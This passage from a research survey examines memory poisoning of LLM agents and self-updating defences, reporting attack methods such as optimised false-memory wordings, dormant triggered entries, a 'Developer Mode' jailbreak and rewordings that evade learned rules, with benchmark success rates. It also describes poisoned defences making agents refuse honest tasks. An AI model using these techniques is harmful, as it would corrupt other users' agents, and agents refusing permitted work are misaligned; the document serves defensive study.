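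Those scores measure what a model can do before users fine-tune it. How well an open-weight model learns from honest fine-tuning matters at least as much, but there is less evidence about it. Li and colleagues list this ability among the requirements for immunisation, but their experiments measure only resistance to harmful training. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON largely preserves this ability. In *Gradient Immunity*, the protected layer let most safe examples through on the easier datasets, but on a harder one the developer could block more harmful examples only by also blocking more safe ones. Some honest users need to train on harmful examples. If a company were training its copy to recognise and report dangerous requests, the layer would block much of the training data it needs.

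## Agents that store what they read in memory

An attacker who gets a false note into an agent's memory changes how the agent behaves for somebody else, whereas someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model changes only that copy. The attacker usually can't see the victim's memory, and so can't watch the system change as a malicious federated client can. But anyone can install or open an account with many of these agents, so an attacker can privately try different wordings until one works.

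### From a document to a later session

An agent's short-term memory is the text of the current session, which it loses when the session ends. Its long-term memory is a store that lasts. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe how the store works in two steps. During a session with input $U$ (the user's request and any attached document), a writing mechanism $W$ adds entries to the store $M$:

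$$M' = M \cup W(U, M)$$

In a later session with input $U'$, a retrieval mechanism $R$ selects entries, and the model $G$ produces its answer from the new input and those entries:

$$y = G\big(U',\, R(U', M')\big)$$

The original document no longer appears in the second formula, so the attacker doesn't have to be present when the harm occurs. Some products give the model every stored entry, some retrieve only the entries most similar to the request, and some use a separate model to choose.

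*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four write channels by what starts the write and what decides its content.

- **Explicit instruction.** Text in the session tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as worded.
- **Standing policy.** The operator's instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems useful. The model judges which parts of its reading qualify.
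- **Compaction.** When a session grows too long or ends, the agent summarises it and stores the summary. An attacker can make a document long enough to set this off, and can repeat a claim so that it looks important.
- **Experience turned into procedure.** After completing a task, the agent writes down the steps as a reusable skill. If an attacker has slipped in a step that ran without error, the agent keeps it, and later revisions of the skill may build on it.

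All four help honest users, but attackers can use them too, because the model receives the user's words, web pages and tool output as one stretch of text and can't reliably identify who wrote each part. Most agents store an entry without checking it or recording where it came from.

One accepted entry can do harm repeatedly. Suppose each later session on a related topic has a 17% chance of retrieving the entry and acting on it. If the sessions were independent, the chance that at least one of ten sessions would be harmful is $1 - 0.83^{10}$, or about 84%. Real sessions are not independent, since an entry that fails to match one request may fail to match similar ones. Even so, a test with a single later session can understate the danger.

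When Pulipaka and colleagues had a separate model choose entries from the memory store, it retrieved the false entry in 90% to 98% of sessions on a related topic and in 3% to 18% of others. Once retrieved, the entry influenced 42% to 89% of related sessions, depending on the assistant and the task, and at most 17% of unrelated ones.

### MPBench

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure whether an attack gets an entry into an agent's memory and whether that entry affects the agent later. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with default settings and the same underlying model, gpt-oss-120b. Each of the 3,240 attack cases gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising a file or handling an email, with hostile text in the material it has to read. After the session, another language model checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction or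 a paraphrase. A new session then raises a related topic, and the checking model assesses whether the agent's behaviour reflects the false entry.

The table gives the share of attacks that reached memory ("stored") and the share of those entries that affected the later session ("used").

| Attack | Channel | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, used | HERMES, stored | HERMES, used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
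| Direct command to remember something | instruction | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Command that takes effect when the user gives a common reply | instruction | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Claim repeated until it looks important | compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| False fact that looks worth saving | policy | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| Invented record of a past success | policy | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
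| Harmful step in a reusable skill | procedure | – | – | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

OpenClaw doesn't write skills from experience, so the sixth attack ran only on HERMES. Dash and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 50.46%, the mean of 34.25% and 66.67%. This rate counts entries that reached memory, whether or not they later did harm. Multiplying each attack's rate of reaching memory by its rate of later doing harm gives the share of attempts that succeeded from start to finish, which averages about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES.

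Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that write to memory and retrieve from it more readily are proportionally easier to poison. HERMES has a more permissive policy than OpenClaw on what to save, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, a limit that hostile text can easily reach. It also places its memory in the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves entries only when the model searches for them.

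### What two agents can show

Two agents are too few to establish a relation between how readily an agent writes to memory and how vulnerable it is. Even if readiness had no effect, the readier of two agents would be the more vulnerable one half the time. HERMES did worse on all five shared attacks, but this adds little because every comparison is between the same two designs. The agents also differ in several other ways. HERMES, for instance, puts memories among the operator's instructions, where the model may be more likely to obey them, however often it retrieves them. Dash and colleagues also use each agent's design to infer how readily it writes to memory. A direct measure would be the share of useful, harmless facts that each agent stores.

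Changing one setting in one agent would be more convincing, and two other groups have done this for retrieval. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, attacked an agent that answers questions about hospital records. When the agent retrieved three entries per question, the attack succeeded in 6% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and never with a small Llama model. The rates were 20% and 13% with five entries, and 38% and 27% with ten.

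Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, also found, on a larger benchmark, that retrieving more entries led to more corrupted answers. Accuracy on honest tasks was very low when the agent retrieved nothing, but levelled off once it retrieved a single entry. On these tasks, then, entries beyond the first added risk without making the agent more useful.

There is less evidence on how an agent's willingness to write to memory affects poisoning. Pulipaka and colleagues moved models between memory set-ups modelled on those of different providers. GPT-5.5 stored almost every false entry under the set-up modelled on OpenAI's, and fewer under those modelled on Claude's and Gemini's. The design around the model therefore affects what gets stored, but these set-ups differ in how documents appear, in the memory tool and in the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, so the comparison can't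 separate the effects of these differences. An agent that never writes to memory can't be poisoned through it. Nobody in these studies has varied an agent's willingness to write step by step between that extreme and HERMES, as Kloft and Laskov did for the detector's window with their formulas.

### Three ways of storing the same text

MemPoison contains 1,227 cases, which Gao and colleagues checked by hand and ran on ten language models. They stored the same material in three forms: as intact chunks of text, one for each message or tool result; as single facts; and as raw text with notes and a summary of the whole episode. The agent always retrieved the three entries that shared the most words with the request.

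Without a defence, the agents gave the attacker's answer in 67.9% of cases when they stored intact chunks, 63.1% when they stored notes and summaries, and 56.6% when they stored single facts. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower figure for facts to dilution, because splitting a hostile message can separate parts that only work together. The agents also retrieved three entries whatever their size, so the model received less text when the entries were single facts, which may explain part of the difference.

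The form of the attack mattered more. A single harmful entry corrupted 45.4% of answers. Spreading the harmful message over several innocent-looking entries raised the figure to only 51.7%, because the agent had to retrieve all the pieces together. Entries that stayed inactive until a particular situation arose, such as the end-of-month accounts, succeeded in 76.7% of cases. A filter that inspects one entry at a time can detect little in the last two kinds, because the harm appears only when the entries are combined or the situation arises.

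### An earlier attack on a memory already in use

MINJA, an attack from 2025, targets agents with a shared memory. An ordinary user asks questions that lead the agent to store misleading examples, which it then retrieves when other users ask questions. MINJA's developers reported that more than 95% of injections succeeded and, on most datasets, more than 70% of attacks. These high rates may depend on memories that are emptier than real ones. Sunil and colleagues examined this possibility in January 2026 by re-testing MINJA. In the hospital test, the attacker wanted questions about one patient to return another patient's data.

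The attack succeeded in 62% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama when the memory started empty. When Sunil and colleagues first put six correct entries into the memory, two of them about the same patient, success fell to 6.7% and 0%. Using four attack messages instead of two made no significant difference.

This happened because the agent ranked entries for retrieval by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. An honest question named only the victim, while the attacker's entries also named the other patient and contained extra instructions, so the correct entries were closer to the question. More attack messages of the same kind were just as far from it. Correct entries seem to help even when hostile ones are retrieved too. An agent that retrieved up to ten entries from a memory of six correct and four hostile ones would retrieve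 them all, yet GPT-4o-mini gave the wrong patient's data in only 38% of trials.

Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very hard in a real hospital system with millions of records. The test is small for such a conclusion, with one pair of patients and one question. It also used 50 attack wordings written in advance, none of which took account of how the agent ranks entries. An attacker who knew the ranking could write entries that resemble the expected question. Pulipaka and colleagues automated this for agents that compare meanings instead of characters. Given a list $Q$ of likely future requests, a language model searches for the rewording $\tilde m$ of a false memory that is on average most similar to them:

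$$\max_{\tilde m}\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \text{sim}\big(e(\tilde m), e(q)\big)$$

Here $e$ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a second model rejects rewordings that change what the attacker intended. The search needs no access to the victim's memory.

Gao and colleagues also tested longer histories, using two existing memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT. Increasing the number of stored records from 50 to 500 lowered the rate of corrupted answers by 11 to 25 percentage points, which supports Sunil and colleagues' main finding. But 39% to 44% of answers were still corrupted at 500 records. Only about a tenth of the background records came from the same field as the task, so few were similar enough to displace the false entry. In the hospital test, by contrast, a third of the correct entries concerned the patient under attack. A large memory probably protects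 an agent only if it already holds correct entries on the same subject as the false one.

Corruption also depended on the retrieval method. With Mem0, ranking by meaning alone, rather than by meaning and shared words together, cut corruption at 500 records to about 21% and improved accuracy on honest tasks.

### The same defences against a base attack and an adaptive one

Most of these attacks were not tailored to a particular defence. *Hidden in Memory* compares fixed and adaptive versions of one attack, using four defences and six models.

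The attacker controls a document that the user gives to an assistant, and wants the assistant to store a false memory about the user. Pulipaka and colleagues looked for a reusable wording that would carry any such memory in any document:

1. A language model proposes a wording.
2. The researchers insert it in a batch of documents and record whether the assistant stores the intended memory.
3. A second model reads the failures and explains what went wrong.
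4. The first model revises the wording, and the cycle repeats.

The choice among the best candidates depends on how well they work on assistants not used in the search. Feedback greatly raised the attack's success rate even when there was no defence. An older attack that hides the message in an invented customer review got a false memory into GPT-5.5 for 4.2% of 500 documents, and into Gemini 3.1 Pro for 62.4%. With the wording from the search, the rates were 99.8% and 88.6%. Someone who tested only with the invented review would have concluded that GPT-5.5 was much safer.

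Pulipaka and colleagues found the base attack by searching against undefended assistants. For the adaptive variant, they repeated the search with access to the defended prompt. All four defences change the assistant's instructions or how outside text is presented to it. Plain hardening tells the assistant not to form memories from instructions in outside content. Optimised hardening uses an automatic method, GEPA, to refine such an instruction against attacks that evade it. Spotlighting wraps outside content in markers and tells the assistant to store nothing from inside them. The fourth combines plain hardening with spotlighting.

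The first table covers false memories about preferences, beliefs and conversational behaviour. Each cell gives the percentage of 500 documents that planted the memory, first under the base attack and then under the adaptive one.

| Model | No defence (base attack only) | Plain hardening | Optimised hardening | Spotlighting | Plain hardening and spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
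| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

The second covers 200 documents meant to change what an agent does, for example which tools it uses or where it sends files.

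| Model | No defence (base attack only) | Plain hardening | Optimised hardening | Spotlighting | Plain hardening and spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 83.5 / 56.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 70.0 / 59.5 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 82.5 / 69.5 | 2.0 / 7.0 | 2.0 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
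| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 53.0 / 73.0 | 2.5 / 37.5 | 1.0 / 1.5 | 2.5 / 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5 | 66.0 / 74.5 | 0.0 / 4.0 | 40.5 / 22.0 | 28.0 / 14.5 |

Optimised hardening looks clearly best under the base attack. Averaged over the six models in the first table, it let through 1.3% of false memories, against 14.9% for hardening with spotlighting. Under the adaptive attack, the averages were 17.9% and 14.8%. For DeepSeek under optimised hardening, the paper's text gives 21.8% but its table gives 25.2%. An operator using Kimi would have seen little difference between the two defences in the base test, at 6.2% and 3.4%, but under the adaptive attack the rates were 64.6% and 3.0%. With DeepSeek, optimised hardening remained much better under the adaptive attack.

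Optimised hardening may have become so much less effective because its instruction was based on particular attacks, and a new search could find wordings those attacks had not covered.

The adaptive attack did better than the base attack in 19 of the 48 combinations and worse in 16. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the base attack, so the 16 lower results show that a single run of the search can miss the strongest attack. A fairer estimate would use the higher of the two results for each combination, though even that is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The zeros for Claude and Gemini are also lower bounds, although they are better evidence than most because they come from two searches and 700 documents.

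Storing a memory is only the first step of an attack. Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that, with no defence and a single attack, between 41% and 74% of attempts to change conversational behaviour would succeed from start to finish in related sessions, depending on the model. For attempts to change agent actions, the range is 3% to 66%. They also tried attacks by hand on public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 trials. They chose attacks that had already succeeded, so these counts confirm that the problem exists in live products but don't measure how common it is.

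### Defences that refuse to remember

A useful defence has to refuse hostile entries much more often than honest ones, but attack success measures only how many hostile entries get into memory. For example, a defence that refuses nine out of ten entries at random would cut the share of hostile entries stored from 60% to 6%, but the agent would also fail to store nine tenths of what its user wanted it to keep.

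As an extreme case, Gao and colleagues tested a control that rejects every update, and it blocked all the attacks. They then removed an essential fact from the agent's starting memory and supplied it later as a legitimate update, so the agent had to learn it to do its task. With the control rejecting that update too, the agent's accuracy was 2.2%.

Their main results table shows the percentage of corrupted answers for each of the three forms of attack, and accuracy when nobody attacks, but it doesn't show this kind of drawback.

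| Defence | Single entry | Split over several entries | Inactive until triggered | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 94.4 |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| Language model that judges each entry | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 93.8 |
| Consistency check | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 93.7 |
| Consistency check, novelty filter and source ranking | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 93.8 |

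Accuracy hardly falls in any row, but the last column doesn't show whether the consistency check and the combined defence would accept an honest correction. The agent starts this test with the facts it needs, and those two defences let these facts into memory without examining them. Gao and colleagues set the adjustable thresholds to keep 85% of harmless memories in a separate sample, which means losing the other 15%.

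The rule behind the consistency check suggests which ones it would lose. For a new entry $x$ and an existing trusted entry $m$, the risk is

$$r(x, m) = \min\big(1,\; 0.45\,a + 0.35\,s + 0.20\,u\big)$$

where $a$ measures how far the wording overlaps, $s$ indicates a conflict in details such as web or email addresses, and $u$ indicates words like "replace" or "switch". The check rejects entries above 0.58. Take an honest note that a company has replaced its old server address with a new one. If $s$ and $u$ both count in full, the risk is already 0.55, and an overlap of 7% with the old note is enough for rejection. The rule thus blocks the corrections that a memory most needs. An attacker who knew it could avoid the telltale words, and the overlap would then have to exceed 51%.

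Sunil and colleagues tested a defence that was too strict with one model and too lenient with another. It gives each entry a trust score from 0 to 1, based on a language model's judgement, a search for suspicious patterns, and the correct answers from the dataset. A working hospital agent would not have those answers. With GPT-4o-mini as agent and judge, the defence rejected all 23 entries that reached it, so no poison got in but the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Every accepted entry scored 1.0, so a later filter based on the same scores would have removed none of the poisoned ones.

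Detectors built for prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in what a model reads) can also flag harmless inputs. Dash and colleagues tested four on MPBench. DataFilter flagged 23% of the attacks and 53% of harmless inputs, which is worse than flagging at random. PromptArmor, which uses a model with 70 billion parameters, caught 68% of attacks and flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs such as commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help. The attacks came from templates fixed in advance, so these figures may overstate how well the detectors work.

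Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether models with plain or optimised hardening still saved memories when users directly asked them to, and all the models did so reliably. These are the easiest honest writes to protect, because the words come from the user. But an assistant is also useful because it can pick up a deadline from an email or a new address from a supplier's letter. Spotlighting, as they apply it, tells the assistant to form no memories from such material, honest or not.

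## Defences that learn from the attacks they see

Most of the defences described so far stay the same during an attack, while an adaptive attacker can improve with every attempt. A defence could improve too, by adding a rule against each successful attack. But attackers would then supply the examples these rules are based on, so the defence would have its own update channel.

### How Self-Evolving Defense writes a rule

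*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) presents SED, a defence of this kind for AI agents. SED keeps a library of written rules and adds the relevant ones to the agent's instructions, without ever changing the model's weights. Each task goes through the following steps.

1. SED compares the user's request with the text of the stored rules and selects up to three that resemble it most, with no more than two from the same family. It also adds the general rule that covers each of them.
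2. The agent reads these rules along with its instructions and carries out the task.
3. A judge, which is a separate call to the same language model, reads the full record of the session, including the agent's actions and the results from its tools. It decides whether the agent did something harmful.
4. If the judge finds no harm, SED stores nothing. If it finds harm, SED saves the record with a diagnosis of what went wrong.
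5. A further call turns the saved record into as many as three rules. Each rule states when it applies, which signs to look for and how to respond.
6. SED places the new rules in a tree. It merges duplicates and can write a general rule to cover several specific ones.

In one test, a user told the agent to enter a fictional "Developer Mode" and write false claims about election fraud, and the agent complied. SED then wrote a rule for requests that the agent drop its guidelines and adopt an unrestricted persona. Under this rule, the agent should refuse the role-play but still carry out any harmless task within it.

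New rules affect only later sessions, so an attack usually has to succeed once before SED can learn from it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a guard that updates itself in a live product, criticises defences that store past attacks for this same weakness and for coping poorly with variants of those attacks. SED's general rules are meant to catch such variants.

### Static and learning defences under adaptive attack

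Le and colleagues tested SED on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent. Two of the attacks were fixed, one using plain requests and the other using jailbreaks prepared in advance. The other two, X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo, revise their prompts in response to the defended agent's replies, up to a set number of queries. The table shows attack success rates.

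| Defence | Plain requests | Prepared jailbreaks | X-Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 8.2% | 39.9% | 97.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 15.0% | 9.6% | 35.2% | 93.4% |
| SED | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 17.8% |

Llama Guard 3, a classifier that screens inputs, stopped almost all plain requests. Le and colleagues conclude that a guard that stops a fixed attack almost completely still fails in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapts, but that figure comes from X-Teaming alone. Llama Guard 3 and SafeHarbor, which retrieves rules from a fixed memory, both failed more than nine times in ten against AutoDAN-Turbo.

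The adaptive attacks also worked better on the undefended agent, so the guards had a harder task. But the guards also stopped a smaller share of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate of plain requests by 89% but that of X-Teaming by only 20%.

SED's advantage over the static guards was much smaller on other models. With Kimi K3 as the agent, X-Teaming succeeded in 10.5% of cases against SED and 13.9% against SafeHarbor. With GLM-5.2, the rates were 8.5% and 10.1%. The exception was AutoDAN-Turbo on GLM-5.2, which succeeded in 7.1% of cases against SED and 23.1% against SafeHarbor.

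To see how much continued learning adds, Le and colleagues froze SED's library after 100 harmful requests and let X-Teaming keep attacking GLM-5.2. Over the whole run, the attack succeeded in 23.4% of cases with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen library and 9.4% when SED kept learning. Most of the protection therefore came from rules SED had written before the freeze.

These attackers adapted to the agent's replies but had no access to SED's rules, and none tried to make SED learn the wrong lesson. Le and colleagues warn that the library could accumulate rules that are too restrictive. On a set of harmless tasks, a frozen library lowered the agent's score from 66.9% to 64.7%, and the score fell to 63.1% when SED kept learning during those tasks. Some tasks had a legitimate goal but involved a step that looked harmful, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge reported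 harm, and the resulting rules blocked similar honest tasks.

### One successful attack and the honest work it blocks

Two months later, Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, showed that an attacker can cause this failure deliberately. In a simulated Slack workspace, the attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent reads, telling the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The attacker never writes to SED's memory, whereas in ordinary memory poisoning the agent stores the attacker's own claim.

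If the agent obeys, the judge correctly reports harm and SED writes rules to prevent a repeat. A good rule would forbid membership changes requested in untrusted material. SED also wrote rules that treated all membership changes as dangerous, so the agent refused when its own user asked it to invite a colleague. As in Nelson's attack on the spam filter, the defence generalised wrongly from a correct label.

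Noor and Jiang used Nemotron, an open-weight model, as the agent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to judge episodes and write rules. In the clean condition, SED had processed one ordinary injection attack. In the poisoned condition, it had also processed one successful membership attack. They then froze the memory, tested the agent on five honest membership tasks and four unrelated ones, and repeated the experiment ten times. They also ran the agent once without any memory.

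| Measure | No memory | Clean SED | Poisoned SED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest membership tasks completed | 5 of 5 | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Runs that refused at least one of them | – | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unrelated tasks completed | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Successful injections | 6 of 6 | – | 0 of 60 |

One attack cut the completion of honest membership tasks from 100% to 36%, while SED still blocked the original injection every time. In a second batch of ten runs, completion was 52%. Noor and Jiang attribute the difference to variation in the model service. Further poisoned episodes did not broaden the rules.

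SED did not delete the harmful rules during later honest use. Completion recovered only to about 60–65%, and requests to add several people at once were still affected. This is partly because the judge detects no harmful action when the agent wrongly refuses an honest request, so SED stores nothing and has no example from which to correct the rule.

The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b each obeyed it in seven of eight Slack trials, and poisoning also reduced gpt-oss-120b's honest work. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 never obeyed in eight trials each, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. Noor and Jiang limit their claim to susceptible agents, but eight trials are weak evidence of how a model would respond to an attacker who searches for a better wording, as Pulipaka and colleagues did for memory poisoning.

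More direct attacks on SED failed. Noor and Jiang tried to get their own instructions copied into a rule, to bury a useful rule under others, and to manipulate the tree into producing an unsafe general rule. They also planted false reports of harmful actions, which never fooled the judge in ten cases, and split a harmful act into innocent-looking steps, which the judge recognised in all three cases. The tests were small and the attacks were not refined over many attempts, but the results suggest that broad generalisation from a real attack is easier to exploit than the judge or the stored text.

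The failure can occur without an attacker. In separate tests, the judge sometimes reported harm when the agent added an internal colleague or summarised a restricted channel for someone with permission to read it. SED could then write a restrictive rule from honest behaviour. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

### What a count of blocked attacks leaves out

A test that counted only blocked attacks would have given the poisoned SED a perfect score, because a rule against all membership changes blocks malicious ones too. Le and colleagues recognise the problem in how they define SED's goal:

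$$\min \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B} U_t \ge (1-\delta)\,U_0$$

Here $y_t$ is 1 if the attack in episode $t$ succeeds, $B$ is the set of episodes with a measurable task, and $U_t$ is 1 if the agent completes that task. $U_0$ is the undefended agent's completion rate without attacks, and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable relative loss. An agent that refused everything would achieve the ideal value of zero on the left but fail the condition on the right.

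Even a test that includes honest tasks can miss the damage if it reports only their average. AgentDojo, the benchmark that Noor and Jiang used, has 97 user tasks. If the agent lost 64% of its success on five of them and none on the others, its average would fall by only 3.3 percentage points. An operator might accept that drop in exchange for security without noticing that the agent now failed most requests to add someone to a channel. The test needs honest tasks that closely resemble the attacks.

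*WAPP* (2026), a study of web-firewall rules learned from live traffic, measured both missed attacks and false alarms. Either measure alone would have made one of the firewalls it tested look safe to use. When 1% of the training records for a username field were poisoned, the firewall let through all ten test attacks but still raised no false alarms. In two other cases, a stronger defence kept poisoning from letting attacks through but exceeded the study's 5% limit on false alarms.

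One remedy is to give the rule writer a similar harmless example along with each attack. *Membrane* (2026) stores harmful cases with similar harmless ones and records what distinguishes them. Removing those distinctions raised its false refusal rate on one benchmark from 6.3% to 20.5%. The method doesn't fully protect against poisoning. Noor and Jiang report that poisoning 20% of Membrane's memory raised attack success only from 2.1% to 2.5%, but raised false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%.

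Noor and Jiang tried this remedy on SED and compared it with an automatic check. For each proposed rule, the check generates eight honest requests for the same kind of action and tests whether the rule would block them. It also looks for rules that apply regardless of who requested the action. If a rule is too broad, SED has two chances to narrow it, and the narrowed rule must still detect the original attack.

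| Agent | Poisoned SED | With an honest example | With the automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 52% | 82% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The figures are completion rates for honest membership tasks. SED blocked all 60 injections in each case. The check resembles Nelson's RONI, but it generates honest requests close to the attack, so it is more likely to detect narrowly targeted harm. Neither remedy restored full service, partly because the agent sometimes refused honest requests that the rule explicitly allowed.

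### CAITLYN: rewriting attacks to avoid learned rules

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that scans outside material before it reaches an agent. One part applies existing rules, which are either short programs or prompts for a language model. A slower part writes new rules from attacks that got through. A new rule must match every example of the attack and may flag no more than one of five harmless samples. A further filter removes rules that look too broad.

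Liang and colleagues tested the system on 200 attacks, such as a file that lists a genuine security contact and then adds the attacker's address. On the agent OpenClaw, attacks succeeded in 77.0% of cases with the original rules and 38.5% after learning. The 200 cases include the 100 from which CAITLYN learned, so this drop overstates its success on new attacks. The checks rejected most proposed rules, and only four of the 24 they accepted survived the final filter. Those four rules stopped three of the nine families of attack but left four others with success rates of at least 83%.

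They then gave an adaptive attacker the source of the four rules. For each attack that CAITLYN had blocked, a language model could try up to five rewordings and learn whether each got through. Each rewording had to keep the attacker's original target, such as a particular address or command. The 113 blocked cases divided as follows.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| The target itself matched a rule, so no valid rewording could escape | 50 |
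| A rewording escaped | 38 |
| The attacker used all five queries without success | 25 |

The attacker therefore got through in 34% of all blocked cases, but in 60% of those where escape was possible. Escape was impossible in the other cases because the attacker had to keep the same target. A real attacker might register another address or use a different command. With more than five queries, the attacker might also have succeeded in some of the 25 failures.

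Liang and colleagues next gave CAITLYN the 38 attacks it had missed as new examples. CAITLYN wrote one more rule, which caught all 38, but false alarms on harmless material rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. An agent that reads 200 harmless documents a day would have four of them blocked instead of about one. Liang and colleagues say that CAITLYN rapidly closes such gaps, but they tested the new rule only on the attacks used to write it. The attacker didn't get a second turn, so the experiment doesn't show how many rounds the defence could survive or whether false alarms would keep rising.

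Liang and colleagues discuss poisoning of CAITLYN's shared rule library but do not measure it. CAITLYN installations can exchange attack samples and rules through a cloud service, where an attacker could submit false ones. They argue that the risk is limited because sharing is off by default, a human expert reviews each contribution, and no remote rule is activated automatically. Their analysis excludes attackers who get a plausible contribution past the reviewer or steal an operator's login.

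The local library may be a more direct target, because CAITLYN, like SED, learns there from the attacks it encounters. The model that writes the rules doesn't see the raw text of the triggering attack, which makes it harder for an attacker to dictate a rule, but the attacker still chooses the example. A rule that blocks a whole category of harmless documents could pass the test with five harmless samples if few of them belong to that category. Nobody has yet tried Noor and Jiang's attack on CAITLYN.

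### Speed, permission to update, and withdrawal

The side that updates faster has an advantage. *CoDeL* (2026) illustrates this with an attacker and an agent defence that train against each other.

| Who updates | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Only the defence | 40.4% | 0% |
| Only the attacker | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The zero in the second row is less impressive than it looks because the set of attacks was fixed. Most of the fall came in the first three rounds, after which the defence had little left to learn. When both sides updated, they took turns, but a real attacker need not wait for the defence. By default, CAITLYN waits an hour between updates and makes at most ten a day, to prevent attackers from running up its costs. In the tests it scanned a text in 2.1 to 2.5 seconds, so an attacker could check five rewordings in well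 under a minute, not counting the time to write them.

Training against an adaptive attacker also gives limited protection once the defence stops changing. *DARWIN* (2026) reports that its evolving attack succeeded more than 92% of the time against released defences from LSA and MAGIC, two earlier projects that trained attacker and defender together. Frequent updates can reopen weaknesses that earlier rounds had closed if training uses only the latest opponent. *FORK* (2026) therefore keeps every earlier version of its attacker and guard.

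The choice of who may trigger an update affects both speed and security. With SED, anyone whose text the agent reads and obeys can trigger one. Requiring a person to approve each update would make poisoning harder but give attackers more time before each update. If only unusual traffic can trigger updates, harmful content that looks ordinary may never reach the learning process, as *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* points out. *FORK* gives its guard more information than its attacker, which learns only from what an outsider could observe. The guard learns from the full record, including whether an attacker later exploited one of the guard's own messages.

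SED and CAITLYN both store rules that people can read, so an operator can find and withdraw a bad rule more easily than a bad change to a model's weights. CAITLYN also retires unused rules and penalises those that cause false alarms. If it has no sample of the attack, it first runs a new rule without letting the rule block anything. A rule based on a real sample can take effect at once if the operator's settings allow it, and an attack like Noor and Jiang's would provide one.

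Deleting an over-broad rule may let the original attack back in, so narrowing it is usually safer. To narrow the rule, the operator has to know which refusals were wrong, and often only users can tell. Their complaints would then become another update channel, which an attacker could use to object to rules that work.

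## How to test a defence against an attacker who adapts

Nasr and colleagues looked for attacks that would get past each of 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the most resistant detector still let 71% through. These defences deal with jailbreaks and prompt injection, so the figures don't measure how well defences protect an update channel. But the original tests had flaws that also appear in work on poisoning. Researchers had reused a fixed list of old attacks, or had run a general-purpose search with little compute and without adjusting it to the defence.

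Testers can avoid these flaws by starting with a threat model and reporting the worst result they can find alongside the system's usefulness to honest users.

### What the test should estimate

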